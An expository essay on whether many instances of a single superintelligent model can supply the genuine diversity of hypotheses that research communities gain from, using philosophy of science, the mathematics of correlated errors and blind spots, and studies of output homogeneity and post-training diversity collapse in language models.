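# Can One Superintelligence Generate Genuine Diversity of Hypotheses?

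## What would count as genuine diversity inside one system?

A group of inquirers has diverse hypotheses to the extent that its members propose, test and defend different explanations of the same facts. Philosophers of science credit this diversity with part of the success of research communities. The question is whether a single superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including research, could supply that diversity by itself.

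Suppose a disease of unknown origin has five candidate causes: a virus, a toxin, an inherited defect, a dietary deficiency and an autoimmune reaction. Either 1,000 independent laboratories or 1,000 instances (running copies) of one AI model could study it. Each instance may be a better researcher than anyone in the laboratories, but the thousand together could still lack the laboratories' diversity. The laboratories have different patients, different reagents and directors who trained under different teachers. A bad batch of antibodies distorts only one laboratory's results. A director who has spent twenty years on viruses keeps pursuing a viral cause after a disappointing trial. The instances all run on the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, so if the weights cause one instance to misread a certain blood test, the others will tend to misread it too.

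Developers set a model's weights in stages. They first choose an architecture, the plan of calculation that turns an input into an output; nearly all current language models use one called the transformer. In training, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, they use examples, human preferences and rewards to push the model towards the answers they want. This process gives the model a prior, meaning how likely it considers each hypothesis before seeing the evidence at hand, much as education and a career give a virologist hers. Every instance of the model starts with the same prior. Their answers will still differ, because the model draws each word at random from a range of probable ones, and because an operator can give different instances different documents or instructions. The dispute is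 over how much that variation is worth.

A system could meet the definition of superintelligence without producing diverse hypotheses. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) uses the best human brains as the standard, and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a definition that includes scientific creativity. This standard is an individual brain rather than a research community, so a system could be more creative than any scientist alive and still come back to the same few ideas each time someone starts a new copy.

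### Why research communities gain from diversity

The classic statement of the problem is a fable about chemists in Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). At noon on April 23, 1787, an experiment by Lavoisier shifts the evidence for the old phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49, and the evidence for his own theory from 0.49 to 0.51. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and on Lavoisier's theory in the afternoon. No chemist has made a mistake, yet a two-point difference decides what the whole community works on. A "philosopher-monarch" who could assign chemists to theories would have kept some on each. This arrangement requires some chemists to pursue a theory they don't believe, which a chemist can do if she cares about what the profession eventually learns, even when she thinks the theory second best.

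The gain can be large. In one of Kitcher's models, a line of research that n people pursue succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its intrinsic promise and k measures how quickly extra workers help. In an invented example for the disease, there are 1,000 workers, k is 0.01, and p is 0.4 for the toxin and 0.1 for the virus, ignoring the other three candidates. Assigning everyone to the toxin gives a 40 per cent chance of finding the cause. The best split, with about 569 workers on the toxin and 431 on the virus, gives almost 50 per cent.

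Kitcher thought human scientists may get near such a split through vanity, since a scientist who wants the prize has a better chance of winning it on a less crowded line of research. A single system would not need vanity, because its controlling process could assign 431 instances to the virus, as Kitcher's monarch would. But Kitcher grants his monarch "an unerring eye for detecting the objective merits of theories". A real controller lacks that ability, and it can only divide workers among the theories already on its list.

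Diversity also has to last for the right length of time. The philosopher Kevin Zollman made this point in 2010 with simulated scientists who choose between two methods and learn only about the methods that they or their contacts try. When everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck can make the whole community drop the better method, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities keep both methods alive for longer if they share fewer results or if their members are stubborn, but if both are true, the scientists may never agree. Zollman calls the desirable condition transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test rival ideas and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to teams generally, and finds that many known ways of improving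 a team's answers work by widening the search for solutions or slowing their spread.

Zollman's historical example was the stomach ulcer. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people, found no bacteria in their stomachs, and, on the usual account, led researchers to abandon the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. His method could not detect the relevant organism, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified only in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, dispute this account. They analysed the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before he published. They also describe a field that considered many candidate causes, including stress and inherited predisposition, rather than just acid and bacteria. If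 they are right, the episode does not show the harm of sharing results too widely. It may instead show the effect of a shared assumption, which is closer to the present question. Both before and after Palmer, investigators reported bacteria in the stomach but treated them as accidental because they took a healthy stomach to be sterile.

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks proved in *The Independence Thesis* (2011) that a rule that serves a lone scientist well can fail when a group uses it, and that a group can succeed with rules that might fail its members individually. Under one rule, a scientist tries random alternatives less and less often as evidence comes in. Working alone, she eventually finds the best theory. With busy colleagues, evidence comes in so fast that they may all stop experimenting too soon and settle on a poor theory. Under another set of rules, each scientist has a favourite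 theory, which she tries occasionally while otherwise doing whatever has worked best so far. Any of these scientists could get stuck alone, but as a connected group they converge on a best theory in the long run, provided that each available theory is somebody's favourite.

Copying one excellent researcher a thousand times doesn't guarantee that the group meets that proviso, but a designer could meet it by having 200 instances favour each of the five candidate causes. The theorem would then apply to those five causes, but not to a sixth that nobody had listed.

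### Spread, independence and division

"Diversity" covers several properties here, and they come apart.

Spread of outputs is how much a group's hypotheses differ in content. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measures something similar, the share of the valid answers to a question that a model produces. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but over ten requests, the models tested produced only Euclid's. Independence of errors is how little knowing that one member is wrong helps you predict whether another is. Division of effort means that members work on different rival hypotheses, even if they agree about which is most likely.

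A system can produce a wide spread of hypotheses without making independent errors or dividing the work. Asked what might cause the disease, the 1,000 instances may well produce all five candidates in dozens of variants. But if the model treats a negative result on an unreliable antibody test as ruling out a virus, every instance will wrongly dismiss the virus for the same reason. And if the controller assigns every instance to the candidate that looks most likely, all 1,000 will work on the toxin.

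Uniform answers are not a problem when their sources would have made different errors. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each run their own tests on their own patients, all conclude that the toxin is to blame, and all work on it. Their agreement is strong evidence, because a mistake in one laboratory would not have affected the others.

A system can also divide its effort without any disagreement among its instances. The controller sends 200 instances to each candidate, even though every instance ranks the toxin first, at the same odds and on the same grounds. Kitcher's monarch would approve of this allocation. But the instances all still misread the antibody test, so the 200 working on the virus run it, get a negative result and give up together.

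### Two tests

So whether one system's diversity is genuine depends on the answers to two questions that someone could, in principle, ask about any group of instances.

One test is whether a second instance's verdict adds information. Let H be the hypothesis that the toxin causes the disease. Someone who knows one instance's verdict A assigns H the probability P(H | A). A second verdict B adds information if P(H | A, B) differs from P(H | A). The test has to hold the evidence fixed, because a new experiment would add information by itself.

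Random sampling makes this a matter of degree. Suppose that the model, given a certain file of evidence, blames the toxin in 70 per cent of its runs. The first few dozen verdicts help to establish that figure. The thousand-and-first barely helps at all, because what remains unknown by then is whether the model's leaning is correct, and one more run of the same model has almost no bearing on that. A verdict from a group with a different training could have. (The mathematics of correlated error puts numbers on how quickly the value of extra verdicts runs out.)

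The other question is whether the group can reach a hypothesis that its members' common origin makes them very unlikely to propose. The true cause might be a sixth one, a bacterium living in tissue that every textbook describes as sterile. If the model has a one-in-ten-million chance of proposing it on any attempt, then 1,000 instances making 100 attempts each have about a 1 per cent chance of proposing it at all. A single laboratory whose founder came from veterinary medicine and had seen such infections in animals might raise it at the first meeting. A shared blind spot is a hypothesis that no member can reach, or a mistake that no member can notice, because all have the same origin.

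A group has reached a hypothesis only when some member gives it enough weight to spend time and money on it. Ulcer researchers saw the bacteria under their microscopes but gave them no role in the disease. So an operator who turns up the randomness may get the system to propose that bacteria in supposedly sterile tissue cause a disease, along with thousands of useless ideas. Instances with the original prior may then discard that hypothesis when they sort through the list.

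### Three positions

Some writers hold that a single system can engineer all the diversity it needs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concedes that this diversity does not arise by default, because optimising a model to predict what scientists have already written rewards conformity with them. It proposes building in different priors, training corpora, architectures and learning algorithms, adding adversarial critics, and, when the parts disagree, running an experiment that can distinguish between their assumptions. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), superintelligence may itself emerge from many coordinated agents, each with general abilities like a person's, which divide cognitive labour much as the staff of a research institute do.

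There is some evidence that a single model already does a little of this. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, generate debates among distinct perspectives as they reason, and that amplifying these debates accounts for part of their accuracy on hard problems. Evans and his colleagues reject the idea of one giant mind, but they describe an agent that copies itself, assigns the copies subtasks and recombines the results, which is close to what an engineer of one system would build. Better accuracy does not show that the debaters' errors are independent, since a single reasoner also does better when it checks its work. The stronger argument for this position is that a designer could control the disagreement by setting how many instances defend the virus and when they should stop.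 Disagreements in human communities arise through accident and ambition, and the communities cannot easily end them.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, think that diversity inside one system stays shallow when it all comes from one trained model. A model that criticises its own answer draws on the same probability distribution that produced the answer. If its training data have a gap about some chemical interaction, its internal critics will generally have the gap too, so on their account a committee of such critics does poorly on both tests. They consider random sampling and assigned roles useful, and they allow that an "economist" and a "political theorist" running on one model can build on each other's ideas. But they favour different training data and different architectures for producing errors that are unlikely to coincide. *Epistemic diversity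 across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) likewise locates diversity in models with distinct data sources, architectures or objectives. Singer and Garzino Demo argue mainly from how models work, and how often a model's errors coincide with its critics' errors is an empirical question.

These two positions are closer than they look because "one system" is ambiguous. The objection about a common prior applies in full to a single set of weights, but much of it no longer applies if the system can include new models that the superintelligence trains on different data with different architectures. These models would still share a designer, whose blind spots limit which differences it thinks are worth building. They would often also share a final arbiter, a single process that decides which hypotheses get resources, which are pursued further and which are accepted.

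The remaining position is that separate developers are hardly more diverse than one system, so the contrast is exaggerated. Developers train on much of the same text, mostly with the same architecture, and the laboratories in the disease case are not fully independent either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that human scientists share textbooks, institutions and publication systems, which may leave them with biases they do not recognise. Singer and Garzino Demo hope for plurality, but one of their own examples counts against it. Nearly every major economic model missed the 2008 financial crisis because economists in many separate institutions shared the same assumptions about markets. Similarly, if a thousand laboratories have all learned that a tissue is sterile, they may do no better than a thousand instances of one system.

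A group whose members mostly agree may still have one odd member. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had what looked like rigorous proof that continents could not move, but Kitcher notes that a few geologists, above all Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Geologists of the period agreed closely on average, but whether a group reaches an unlikely hypothesis depends less on its average agreement than on whether it includes someone like du Toit. Models from two developers could agree on nearly everything, yet one might pursue an unlikely hypothesis that the other would not.

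## How much do shared errors reduce the value of many attempts?

Instances of one system can pool their work in two ways. They can combine their answers into a single judgement, such as an estimate of how much of a toxin it takes to make someone ill. Or they can search, with each instance trying something different and the group keeping whatever works. Shared errors reduce the value of both, but a correlation between errors that barely affects a combined judgement can remove most of the value of a search.

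### Combining judgements

Suppose n instances each estimate the toxic dose. Over many such questions, each instance's errors average zero and have variance σ², the average squared error. The correlation ρ measures how strongly two instances' errors are related. It is 0 if knowing one error doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if the two instances always make the same error.

To find the variance of the group's average, add up the n errors and square the sum. The result contains n squared errors, each worth σ² on average, and n(n − 1) products of one instance's error with another's, each worth ρσ². Dividing by n², because the average is the sum divided by n, gives

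variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but the first stays at ρ however many instances there are. Since n independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/n, the correlated group is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. This is its effective number, and for positive ρ it never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.3, ten instances are worth 2.7 independent ones, a thousand are worth about 3.3, and a million are still worth about 3.3.

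*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) considers a decision maker who consults several experts with correlated errors. It describes the upper bounds on the precision and value of their advice as "remarkably low", a result that surprised people in the field. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) aims to give the geometrical intuition behind this result and says that an additional correlated expert contributes "usually very little".

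The disagreement among estimates doesn't reveal the error they share. Suppose each estimate of the toxic dose has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 milligrams, and the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.3. An analyst who treats a thousand such estimates as independent will calculate from their scatter that the average has a typical error of about 0.26 milligrams. The actual figure is about 5.5 milligrams, some twenty times larger.

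The effective number can also rise without the group becoming more accurate. If each instance's error has a part shared by all instances, with variance 9, and an independent part, with variance 21, the correlation between instances is 9/30, or 0.3, and the ceiling is 3.3 judges. If an operator then turns up the randomness until the independent part has variance 81, the correlation falls to 0.1 and the ceiling rises to ten judges. But the average of a very large group still has variance 9, because averaging cancels only the independent parts. The ceiling rose because each instance's error variance tripled, from 30 to 90. A lower correlation between instances is therefore an improvement only if the instances are about as accurate as they were before.

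### One developer or several

Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors correlate at 0.6 between two instances of one developer's model and at 0.3 between models from different developers. A thousand instances from one developer are then worth 1.67 independent judges. If five developers supply 200 instances each, every instance has 199 colleagues with whom it correlates at 0.6 and 800 with whom it correlates at 0.3. The variance of the average is

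σ²(1 + 199 × 0.6 + 800 × 0.3)/1,000 = 0.3604σ²,

so the group is worth 2.77 judges.

Most of the gain comes from the first few developers rather than from the number of instances. Three instances, one from each of three developers, are equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, more than the thousand from a single developer. Even an unlimited number of developers would be equivalent to no more than 3.33, because the correlation between developers would still be 0.3. Real correlations vary with the models and the task. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a mean of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 0.21 among ten models, equivalent to 3.51.

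Human experts' judgments are also correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average, and other studies found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97 in medicine, economics and sport. These figures can't be used directly in the formula above, which needs the correlation between errors, because good forecasters agree partly because they all track the truth.

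Broomell and Budescu model where the overlap comes from. They assume each expert takes a weighted average of the available evidence, plus some noise. Two experts' judgments correlate more when the experts weigh the evidence similarly and when the pieces of evidence are themselves correlated. A designer could get instances to weigh the evidence differently by telling some to rely on autopsies and others on water samples. That would help less if every instance misreads both kinds of evidence in the same way. Their model leaves out such shared misreading because it treats misreading as noise private to each expert.

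### What disagreement contributes

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved an identity that needs no assumption about correlation and holds for any group on any single question:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread.

The members' average squared error equals the group's squared error plus the spread, which is the average squared difference between the members' estimates and the group's mean. This is because each member's error is the group's error plus the difference between that member's estimate and the group's mean. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes, since differences from a mean average to zero.

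Suppose three instances guess 90, 110 and 130 when the true value is 100. Their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The mean guess is 110, and the squared distances from it are 400, 0 and 400, which average 266.7. Subtracting this spread from the average squared error leaves 100, the squared error of the mean guess.

Adding disagreement does not always help, because a new member changes both the spread of the guesses and their average squared error. If a fourth instance guesses 170, the spread more than triples, from 266.7 to 875, but the average squared error rises further, from 366.7 to 1,500, and the group's squared error goes from 100 to 625. A fourth guess of 70 would have brought the group's mean to exactly 100, the correct answer. It is as far off as the guess of 130, but it helps because it is too low and the group's mean was too high. Nobody can tell in advance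 whether an unusual new member will help or hurt, so Krogh and Vedelsby recommend more disagreement on the condition that the members' own errors do not grow.

The identity also shows how little a group can learn from its own agreement. Guesses of 129, 130 and 131 have a spread of less than 1 but a squared error of 900. Because the group's squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as their spread, but it can be far larger. So if instances disagree widely, at least some of them must be badly wrong, but if they agree, they may all be right or all be wrong.

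### Votes and misleading evidence

Many scientific verdicts are yes or no, and the classic result for such verdicts is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and the votes are independent, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) drops the assumption of independence and connects the theorem to free speech, which can help a majority by keeping the correlation between votes low. Models with correlated votes generally find that a majority is still more accurate than a single voter if the correlation is low enough, though the limit depends on the model. In one of the models of Kaniovski (2008), enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less accurate up to a certain size,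 and more accurate after that. With an average of equally skilled, equally correlated estimates, each new estimate always helps at least slightly.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes a situation much closer to that of parallel instances. The jurors all respond to the same evidence, which may be misleading. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to read the evidence correctly, so its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence points the right way.

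Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the file on the disease points to the true cause with probability 0.8, and that each instance reads the file correctly 70 per cent of the time. One instance is then right 62 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 plus 0.2 × 0.3, since an instance that misreads a misleading file gets the right answer by luck). The majority of a thousand instances does better, at almost exactly 80 per cent, but another million instances would not improve on that. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) conclude something similar about crowds in general, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". In a single system, shared training is another source of shared error, like a second file that every instance reads. If training has led every instance to misinterpret one kind of blood test, the limit falls below 80 per cent.

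### Searching, where one success is enough

A search succeeds if any one of its attempts does. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. This is the best argument for running many instances of one model, and it applies even when each instance is unlikely to succeed.

Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that all the instances share a blind spot, so that none can find the answer however often it tries. To keep the average chance per attempt at 1 per cent, let each attempt succeed with probability 1/60 when there is no blind spot. With n attempts, the chance of success is

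0.6 × (1 − (59/60)ⁿ),

which can't exceed 60 per cent.

| Attempts | Success if attempts are independent | Success with a 40% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 48.8% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 60.0% |

The two situations are almost indistinguishable over the first ten attempts. A developer who tested the system with small batches on many problems would see a success rate close to that expected from independent attempts, and would badly overestimate how well a large batch would do.

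The correlation between attempts also gives little sign of a shared blind spot. In this example, the correlation between any two attempts' success is only about 0.007. By the formula for judges, 500 attempts with that correlation are equivalent to about 115 independent ones, which would together succeed 68 per cent of the time, and that percentage would keep rising with further attempts. But the formula uses only the correlation between pairs of attempts. A blind spot affects all of them at once, and it barely shows in that correlation when success is rare.

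An attempt by an outsider can help far more than another attempt by the same system. If the system has failed 500 times, the answer almost certainly lies in its blind spot. Calculated before any attempts are made, adding a 501st attempt by the system raises the overall chance of success by about two in a million. Adding an attempt by someone without the blind spot, also with a 1 per cent chance of success, raises it by 0.4 percentage points, nearly two thousand times as much. This is why a research community can depend on a single Alexander du Toit, even if he is no better a geologist than his colleagues.

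Using several developers helps a search to the extent that their blind spots differ. If five developers each have a 40 per cent chance of a blind spot, independently of one another, the chance that all five have one is about 1 per cent, and a search with 100 attempts from each succeeds 96 per cent of the time. But perhaps half of that 40 per cent comes from something all of them share, such as textbooks that describe a tissue as sterile. In that case, the search can succeed at most about 80 per cent of the time, and adding more developers trained on the same textbooks would not raise that limit.

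### Matching the model to the research

The search model fits work in which success is hard to reach but easy to recognise. A computer can check a formal proof, a counterexample immediately refutes a conjecture, and a laboratory assay shows whether a molecule binds to its target. The averaging model fits work with no such check, such as estimating a dose, forecasting, or deciding whether a body of evidence supports a theory. Most research involves both kinds of work. Someone has to come up with the idea that bacteria live in a tissue thought to be sterile, and then the group has to judge from incomplete evidence whether the idea deserves a costly trial.

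Neither model, in the simple form above, allows for unequal skill. Krogh and Vedelsby show that when judges differ, the best weight for one can be zero, because it is too inaccurate or duplicates the others. If one judge's typical error is twice another's and their errors correlate at 0.5 or more, the best average of the two ignores the worse judge (assuming weights can't be negative). A weaker judge can still be worth including if it differs enough from the others. Broomell and Budescu present Robin Hogarth's formula for the accuracy of a group's average, meaning its correlation with the truth. By this formula, four experts with an accuracy of 0.50 each, who correlate with one another at 0.6, reach 0.60 together, while four with an accuracy of 0.45 who correlate at 0.3 reach 0.65. Choosing the best weights requires knowing these quantities, which people rarely do. Clemen (1989) found in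 *Combining forecasts*, a review of forecasting research, that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones.

Communication can make a group's judgments less accurate, because people who discuss a question before answering tend to make similar errors. But it can greatly help a group that is searching for an answer. If exactly one of 100 ideas is right, 100 searchers who each test one at random have a 63 per cent chance of finding it, because many of them pick the same ideas. If they share a list and never repeat an idea, they are certain to find it. A single system that divides the list among its instances can therefore do better than scattered laboratories searching independently, provided that the right idea is on the list.

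Both models also leave out what a system can learn from failed attempts. In the blind-spot example, the chance that the system has a blind spot rises from 40 per cent to 78 per cent after 100 failed attempts, and to 95 per cent after 200. A system that reasoned this way would stop repeating itself and look for a different kind of researcher, but it would need realistic estimates of how often it has blind spots and how often its attempts succeed when it has none.

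Disagreement can also guide learning. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small neural networks to reproduce a simple wave-shaped function. For each new training example, they chose from 800 random candidates the one on which the networks disagreed most. The group learned significantly better than one trained on random examples. A superintelligence could likewise run the experiment on which its instances' predictions differ most. But if every instance confidently made the same wrong prediction about an experiment, this method would never select it.

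## Do parallel instances of one model explore independently?

A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It scores every candidate for the next word, and a sampling rule turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. The standard rule makes each probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the candidate's score and T is a setting called the temperature. Two instances that have read the same text calculate the same scores, so only the random draw can make their next words differ. Each drawn word becomes part of the text the instance reads before choosing the next, so one unlikely word near the start can lead to a quite different answer.

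Suppose a model's next word will name the cause of a disease, and at temperature 1 it assigns 70 per cent to a toxin, 21 to a virus, 5 to an inherited defect, 3 to a dietary deficiency and 1 to an autoimmune reaction. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the toxin to 47 per cent and raises the autoimmune reaction to about 6. The order stays the same at every temperature, so a thousand instances can give different answers while sharing one ranking. Operators often add top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable candidates until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90 per cent, and discards the rest. At temperature 1, the toxin and the virus together reach 91 per cent, so no instance would name any of the other three causes, however many instances the operator ran.

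Instances differ more when an operator gives them different documents. On a long task they also gather different experience. For example, one instance's first program might crash while another's returns a promising number. Each instance keeps what it has read and done in its context, the text it processes before producing each new word. After a week, a thousand instances might have studied a thousand different groups of patients, but they would still interpret the results with the same weights, so they would share any misreading of the antibody test.

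### One person's second guess

People's errors also have a random part and a fixed part. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions and then asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, but averaging two different people's guesses helped more.

van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, tested the idea on 1.2 million guesses. A Dutch casino chain had held yearly competitions in which visitors estimated how many small objects filled a large transparent container, with a prize of €100,000 for the closest answer, and many visitors guessed several times. Averaging ten guesses from one person turned out to be slightly worse than averaging the guesses of two people chosen at random. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of guesses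 from one person was worth only 1.6 to 2.1 people. Part of that gain came from players learning as they went, and without it the figure was about 1.5.

Their explanation divides each guess's error into three parts: a bias that the whole population shares, a bias peculiar to the person, with variance τ² across people, and random noise, with variance σ². Averaging endless guesses from one person removes the noise and leaves the personal bias, which contributes τ². Averaging single guesses from T different people reduces the personal bias and the noise together, to (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when

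T = 1 + σ²/τ².

The casino data imply that personal bias had about twice the variance of the noise, which gives T = 1.5. This equals the ceiling of 1/ρ on the effective number when ρ is two thirds and errors are measured from the population's shared bias.

For instances of one model, the weights correspond to the person and random sampling to the noise in that person's guesses. The less the model's answers vary between runs relative to its bias, the closer the maximum number of judges they can be worth comes to one. Averaging over people or models doesn't remove a bias they all share. In the 2015 competition, 162,275 people took part, and their typical guess (the geometric mean, which suits such skewed data) was still 86 per cent too high.

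Averaging two guesses from the same player improved accuracy more when the guesses were made further apart. Two guesses entered at the same moment had a correlation above 0.8, and averaging them improved accuracy by 16–18 per cent. When several weeks separated the guesses, the correlation fell to about 0.5 and the improvement rose to about 30 per cent. The players chose their own timing, so something other than the delay may have caused part of this difference. Forgetting is one plausible reason that delay would help, since earlier studies found that a second guess helps more when it rests on different knowledge or assumptions. A new instance of a model has no earlier guess to forget, but its operator can still change the knowledge and assumptions it starts with.

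### How often instances repeat one another

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the largest study of repetition in language models, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests, such as asking for a motto or a product description, from real conversations with a chatbot. They gave 100 of them to each of 25 models, 50 times apiece, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings match, and is near 1 for texts with almost the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones.

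When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto word for word.

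A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers to different requests, such as a slogan and an essay on oxygen, would differ whoever wrote them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, obtained the responses of 43 of the original models. For a fairer comparison, they paired answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The share above 0.8 was 20 per cent when a language model sorted the answers into ideas and 32 per cent when a clustering algorithm did. So a good part of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same question in the same language, at the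 same length and in the same chatty style. A revised text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its comparison with answers to different requests as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Some of the effect remains. When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling rule intended to increase variety, 61.2 per cent of pairs of answers to the same request still had a similarity above 0.8, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the repetition within single models, finding an average similarity of 0.805 across 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They argue that nobody has shown the models to be less diverse than people, because neither study has a usable set of human answers to the same requests, but they do not claim that the models are diverse. They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected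 that language models had written most of the submissions.

Metaphors for time show why the missing human answers matter. Jiang and colleagues had reported that the answers of 25 models fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models for 750 such metaphors and had another model record the comparisons. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and the weaver in 13.6 per cent, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket (the shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers offered several metaphors). In the original study's data, the river had 90.2 per cent and the weaver 3.3 per cent. One idea dominated, with a long tail of rare ones, and the two clusters came from reducing the data to two dimensions. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a model that learned from their writing may have picked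 up the human habit accurately. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Rare answers matter most in a search, where one instance with an odd idea may be enough. The 750 answers in this test contained 37 different comparisons, among them a glacier and a calligrapher. Of these, 26 appeared only in the few answers that listed several metaphors, and never in the hundreds that committed to one. Five of the 15 models wrote most of those lists. A likely reason is that an instance writing a list can see what it has already written and move on, while parallel instances cannot see one another's answers. Someone who wants unusual causes for the disease may get more from one instance asked for thirty causes than from thirty instances asked for one each, though a metaphor is much easier to invent than a plausible cause.

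### Where the narrowing happens

A model that has only learned to predict text gives more varied answers than the same model after post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this change stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer has published the training data and the weights from each stage. They used the small version, with 7 billion weights, and drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from arithmetic to story writing.

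Olmo 3 includes several lines of models trained from the same starting model. The Think line learned to reason at length before answering, first by imitating about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after that stage and imitated about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines next went through preference training, which rewards a model for answers like the better one in each of many pairs, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that pass a check. The RL-Zero models went straight from the starting model to reinforcement learning.

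| Line | Change during imitation | Change during preference training | Change during reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the starting model's semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of its answers. Karouzos and colleagues also calculated the effective number of fully distinct answers among the 16, which fell from about 3.4 for the starting model to about 1.8 for the finished ones. On a set of school arithmetic problems it fell to 1.3. The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. In story writing, one measure of lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line while semantic diversity dropped from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone skimming the finished model's stories could easily miss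 how similar they had become, because the vocabulary was more varied.

The Think line lost most of its diversity while imitating only two teachers, and the Instruct line regained some when it switched to more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data determines when the loss happens and how sharply. But both lines ended at about the same low level, so a wider range of teachers may only delay the loss. Karouzos and colleagues did not test this directly by training otherwise identical models on narrow and broad data.

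RL-Zero's 93 per cent came with much weaker performance. The RL-Zero models answered between 50 and 61 per cent of the arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the starting model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. Reinforcement learning alone may have preserved the starting model's variety partly because it changed so little of the model's behaviour.

### Losing wrong answers

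Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. Suppose the starting model solves a problem correctly in eight of 16 attempts and fails in eight different ways in the rest. A better model that gets 15 right will produce less varied answers even if it uses just as many correct methods. To separate this effect from a loss of correct methods, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity over all the answers and then over only the correct ones, on the six sets of tasks that a program could mark.

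The share of the lost diversity that remained among correct answers depended heavily on the task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was less than 10 per cent, so nearly all of the lost variety had been mistakes. The figure was 38 per cent on a simpler programming set and 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a fixed format, it was 83 per cent, so the model had lost many acceptable ways of answering.

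Sorting a model's rejected hypotheses into mistakes and neglected truths requires knowing the correct answers. When a science has not settled a question, nobody can do this, and training that removes the mistakes may also remove the neglected truths. For example, an examiner in 1970 would have marked "bacteria live in the stomach and cause ulcers" as an error.

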